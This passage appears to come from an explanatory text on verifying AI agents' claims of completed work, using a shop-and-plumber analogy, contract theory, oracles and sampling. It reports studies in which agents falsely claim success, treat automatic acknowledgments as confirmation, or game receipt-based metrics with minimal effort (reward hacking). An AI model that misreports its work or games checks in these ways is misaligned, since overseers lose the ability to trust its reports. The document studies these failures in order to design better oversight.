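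Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that a clever contract can sometimes make an observable fact verifiable. Hart describes their method for the cost of coal, and it would work like this for a plumber whose pay depends on the cost of the job:

1. The plumber states a cost of 100 dollars, although both sides know that it is 60.
2. The shop challenges this and says 60. The plumber immediately pays a large fine to a third party.
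3. The plumber then gets an offer to do the job for 80 dollars, halfway between the two figures.
4. Accepting the offer exposes the lie, because nobody whose cost was 100 would accept 80. The shop then receives the fine. If the plumber refuses, the shop has to pay a fine for a false challenge.

A plumber who foresees all this will state the true cost. But Hart knows of no real contract that uses the method, and concludes that people aren't as rational as it requires. The method also wouldn't help the shop much, since neither the shop nor its agent has seen the pipe. And it depends on an offer that only a liar would accept. Such an offer is easy to construct when the claim is about a cost, but not when it's about whether a customer felt listened to.

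### The oracle problem

Putting the agreement on a blockchain doesn't solve this either. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions hold. The shop might lock 300 dollars in one and have it pay the plumber once the leak has stopped.

Many computers run the same program and must all get the same result. The program therefore can't fetch a web page, which might show different things to different computers, and it can't inspect a plumbing repair. It needs an *oracle*, a person or service that supplies facts from outside. The ledger can prove which oracle wrote "the leak has stopped", when it was written, and that nobody has changed the entry since, but it can't prove that the leak has stopped. A proxy that signs a service's false reply has the same weakness, but a false statement from an oracle also releases the money.

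For some facts, the program can consult several oracles. If $2f+1$ of them report a currency's price and at most $f$ are wrong, the median always lies within the range of the correct reports. With five oracles, this holds even if two report false prices. The method works because anyone can look up a price. Only the plumber and the customer have looked under the sink, so a panel of strangers voting on the plumber's photograph would add no observations of its own. Some systems pay panel members who vote with the majority, which rewards them for predicting each other's votes and may not lead them to the truth.

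### What agents report in simulated homes

A simulator, unlike a real kitchen, records the position and state of every object, so researchers can compare an agent's report of physical work with what happened.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models on 1,000 household tasks, such as finding an object or switching on an appliance. The agent saw only images from its own viewpoint and got no signal that an action had worked. It had to finish with a report, which a program compared with the simulator's hidden record. These are results for four of the models, as shares of all tasks:

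| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | Reported falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it hadn't moved closer to the target or changed anything relevant. The agent may have misjudged the scene or simply used the report as a way to stop, but the study's data can't show which.

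Some models instead reached the goal but never reported anything. InternVL3.5-38B did this in 201 of the 399 tasks where it reached the goal, continuing until it ran out of steps.

Chen and colleagues then told agents after each action whether they had been too far from the object or had run into an obstacle. With this feedback, the share of tasks in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of false reports fell by 9.2 points. GPT-5.4's false-report rate fell by only 3.6 points and stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 23 points, but the share of tasks it completed and reported correctly rose by just 0.9 points. Acknowledging individual actions is evidently not enough for every model.

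The models are old by now, and requiring a report may produce false claims that an agent would not make if it could stop silently. But a second study also found overconfidence, even though the agent's tools reported whether each grab and placement had worked. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot on swapping a mug and a cube. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 classed all 306 of its trials as successes, but only 75.5% were. Some failures occurred because a model treated the task as finished before starting it and refused to begin.

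*EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, includes a case that closely resembles the shop's problem. An agent running on Qwen3.8-Max had to inspect a roadside shelter and report to a certain person. It never obtained the list of features to inspect, so it reported that the roof, posts and bench were intact. The recipient replied, "Your statement has been recorded, thank you." The agent took this as confirmation that the task was complete, although the report lacked the required details about the backrest and the canopy.

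Models don't always do this. In another of Ji and colleagues' cases, GPT-6 Astra couldn't reach the person it needed to ask and reported in its final message that the task was incomplete.

### Results that arrive after the report

The shop probably wants to resolve the complaint so that the customer stays. The agent writes its report on Monday, but the evidence is whether the customer orders again over the following year. The harness can schedule a later check and correct the report, much as it would for an email that bounces.

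Even then, a new order doesn't show that the agent's work caused it. The customer might have stayed anyway, and no ledger records what would have happened without the agent. The shop could estimate the agent's average effect by randomly assigning some complaints to it and giving the other customers a standard refund. But if 60% of customers normally stay and the agent raises this to 65%, the shop would need about 1,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result still wouldn't show whether this particular customer stayed because of the agent.

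### Actions that nobody can hold back or undo

A harness can hold an email until the refund succeeds because the text is complete before it goes out. In a phone call, each sentence the agent says depends on what the customer has just said. The harness can delay the call, but once the call begins, it can't hold the agent's words until the rest of the task is done.

A recording would be good evidence of what the agent said, but it wouldn't help the shop undo it. If the agent promises to pay for the ruined photographs, the shop can withdraw the promise, but the customer has heard it and may already have acted on it.

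Disclosure is worse. Suppose the agent explains a delay by reading out another customer's name and address. The agent can apologize, and the shop can warn the other customer, but no compensating action can make the listener forget. A report that "the error has been corrected" would be misleading even if every record in the shop's database were now right. The shop also can't confirm that the listener told nobody else, because that is an absence claim and the shop doesn't log the listener's conversations.

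The shop can only control the agent effectively before the call. It can give the agent access to one customer's records at a time and forbid it to promise more than a fixed sum. But an agent that can't see other orders also can't discover that the missing parcel went to a neighbour.

### Collecting receipts instead of doing the work

If the shop counts a complaint as resolved once it has receipts for a refund, a plumber's visit and a phone call, an agent can succeed by doing the least work needed to produce those three receipts. It could book the first available plumber and keep the call to ten seconds.

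Economists have studied this problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test in order to get a better performance rating. Their model also explains why homeowners rarely pay remodelling contractors a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive.

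In the model, a contractor divides attention between careful work, $t_1$, which nobody can measure, and timely completion, $t_2$, which the homeowner can measure. The job is worth $B(t_1, t_2)$ to the homeowner, and it is worth nothing without care, so $B(0, t_2) = 0$. The contractor's pay is

$$S = \alpha x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is the measured result, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus and $\beta$ is a fixed sum. The contractor's effort costs $C(t_1 + t_2)$, so an hour of either kind of work is equally tiring.

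If $\alpha$ is positive, only time spent on $t_2$ raises the contractor's pay, so the contractor spends all of it there and the job is worthless. If $\alpha$ is negative, the contractor neglects $t_2$ instead. The best contract therefore has $\alpha = 0$, a fixed wage. This works under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it.

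The conclusion changes if the two kinds of work support each other. Rewarding an agent for opening every file probably helps, because it can't review a file without opening it, but rewarding it for ending phone calls quickly is probably harmful.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents, with training rewards in place of pay. Let $w_i$ be how much the developer values quality $i$, and let $r_i$ be how strongly the evaluation rewards it. The agent acts as if it gave quality $i$ the weight

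$$
\tilde{w}_i =
\begin{cases}
\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\
(1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\lambda$ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the agent. For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, but the evaluation covers only the first, so $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent puts 80% of its effort into the first quality and 20% into the second. The developer would want an even split.

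Wang and Huang also argue that adding tools makes this worse. $T$ tools form $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, and they assume that a fixed share of the pairs can go wrong in ways of their own. If every pair can, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 20 tools give 210, counting the tools themselves. A developer who writes five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 48% with 20. But the assumption is questionable for a shop, where many tools, such as those for printing labels and booking plumbers, hardly interact. The result is also a theorem about a model of agents, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in real ones.

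The shop can still ask for receipts under either theory. Requiring a receipt before the harness displays "completed" does not reward the model for getting one. The danger begins when a developer trains the model on the runs that passed, or when the shop chooses between agents by counting receipts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. One is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. The shop could have one agent handle refunds and bookings under strict checks, and leave customer conversations to a person or a second agent not judged by receipts. The other remedy is to restrict what workers may do when their performance is hard to measure, which supports limiting what an agent can promise on the phone.

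### Smaller steps and tests written in advance

Splitting the complaint into steps that do leave receipts, such as "refund paid", "plumber booked" and "call made", makes the call and effect claims in each step checkable. This takes little extra work if the mechanisms already exist. It helps less with the outcome claim. Ji and colleagues divided each of their 307 tasks into separately checkable steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an average of 75.1% of a task's steps and GPT-6 Astra 70.3%. Yet Astra finished slightly more whole tasks, 60.3% compared with 58.3%.

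That gap is only six tasks, but another of their results is clearer. Six models failed a total of 835 attempts, and in 314 of these the agent had received every reply it needed from the characters in the scene. Receipts for those conversations would have been genuine even though the tasks failed.

The shop can also write acceptance tests before the work starts. For the leak, the plumber could run the tap for ten minutes with dry paper under the joint. The agent must not be able to change the test, and the shop may want to keep some tests secret so the agent can't tailor its work to them. These tests check only the parts of an outcome that someone foresaw. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that commercial builders, unlike home remodellers, often work under contracts that reward finishing on time. They attribute this to standardized work, which lets the buyer specify and monitor quality. Acceptance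 tests should likewise work better for standard repairs than for unusual complaints.

Someone who understands the work well enough has to spend time writing the tests. In a house, someone also has to carry them out, and if the plumber does this, the shop is again relying on the plumber's word.

### Asking the recipient and inspecting a sample

When only the customer can confirm an outcome, the shop can ask them for a signed answer. The question should be about something the customer can see. "Has the cupboard stayed dry since yesterday?" is better than "Are you satisfied?", because a customer may say yes to the second out of politeness. An automatic acknowledgment, like the one in Ji and colleagues' shelter case, does not count as a signed answer.

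Sign-off takes the customer's time, and many customers won't reply. When they don't, the shop should report the outcome as unconfirmed and not treat silence as consent. Sign-off also can't cover what the customer doesn't see, such as the joint behind the wall.

An inspector can look behind the wall, but sending one to every house would cost too much. The shop could inspect a random sample instead. If a share $q$ of repairs are bad, the chance that $n$ inspections find none of them is about

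$$(1-q)^n.$$

When $q$ is 5%, this falls below 5% at $n = 59$. After 59 inspections without a bad repair, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than one repair in twenty is bad. At 60 dollars a visit, those inspections would cost 3,540 dollars.

Sampling estimates the rate of bad repairs, but it doesn't show whether this customer's pipe leaks. The sample has to be random, and nobody should learn which jobs are in it until the report has been submitted. A plumber who risks losing future work may then take more care with every job. An AI agent has no such fear, so sampling improves its behaviour only if the developer uses the results to retrain or replace it. The same method takes much less work for a file review, because a second reviewer can reread ten random files without leaving the office.

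### Holding back the payment

The shop could withhold the plumber's 300 dollars until the customer accepts the repair. Withholding payment gives the plumber a reason to supply evidence, though it adds none by itself, and it determines who bears the loss in the meantime. To cover defects that appear late, the shop could keep back 30 dollars for a year.

It also gives power to whoever decides on acceptance. Hart uses the term *hold-up* for the general problem that once one side has committed itself, the other can demand better terms. The plumber can't take the work back, so a customer might refuse to accept a good repair without 50 dollars off. A deadline limits this, but the contract must then specify whether silence counts as acceptance or refusal. If it counts as acceptance, the payment rests on the same assumption as Fin's assumed resolutions. If it counts as refusal, the plumber can lose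 the money because the customer was away.

A person or a court still has to settle disputes, because the software that holds the money can't inspect the pipe. Payment on acceptance also rewards the work the customer can see, so by Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, it may draw the plumber's attention away from the joint behind the wall.

### Reporting what is uncertain

When none of these methods can confirm the outcome, the agent can still report accurately: "The payment service has paid the $40 refund. The plumber marked the repair as finished at 3:10. The customer hasn't confirmed that the leak has stopped." The first two sentences can come from receipts, and the harness can write the third whenever there is no sign-off. Someone still has to check whether the leak has stopped. Staff may stop reading the reports if they all contain the same warnings.

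A probability is more informative than a general warning. The agent might estimate an 80% chance that the customer will order again within a year. Nobody can prove such an estimate wrong from one customer, but the shop can score many of them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is lowest when $p = q$, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

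DeepSeek V3.1's results on the swapping task illustrate this. Treating its constant belief in success as a probability of 100% gives a score of 0.245. If it had given a probability of 75.5% every time, its score would have improved to 0.185, though it would have been no better at swapping the objects. The method can correct overconfidence about results that arrive late, such as whether customers stay, but not about the quality of a negotiation or the thoroughness of a review unless someone eventually finds out the answer.
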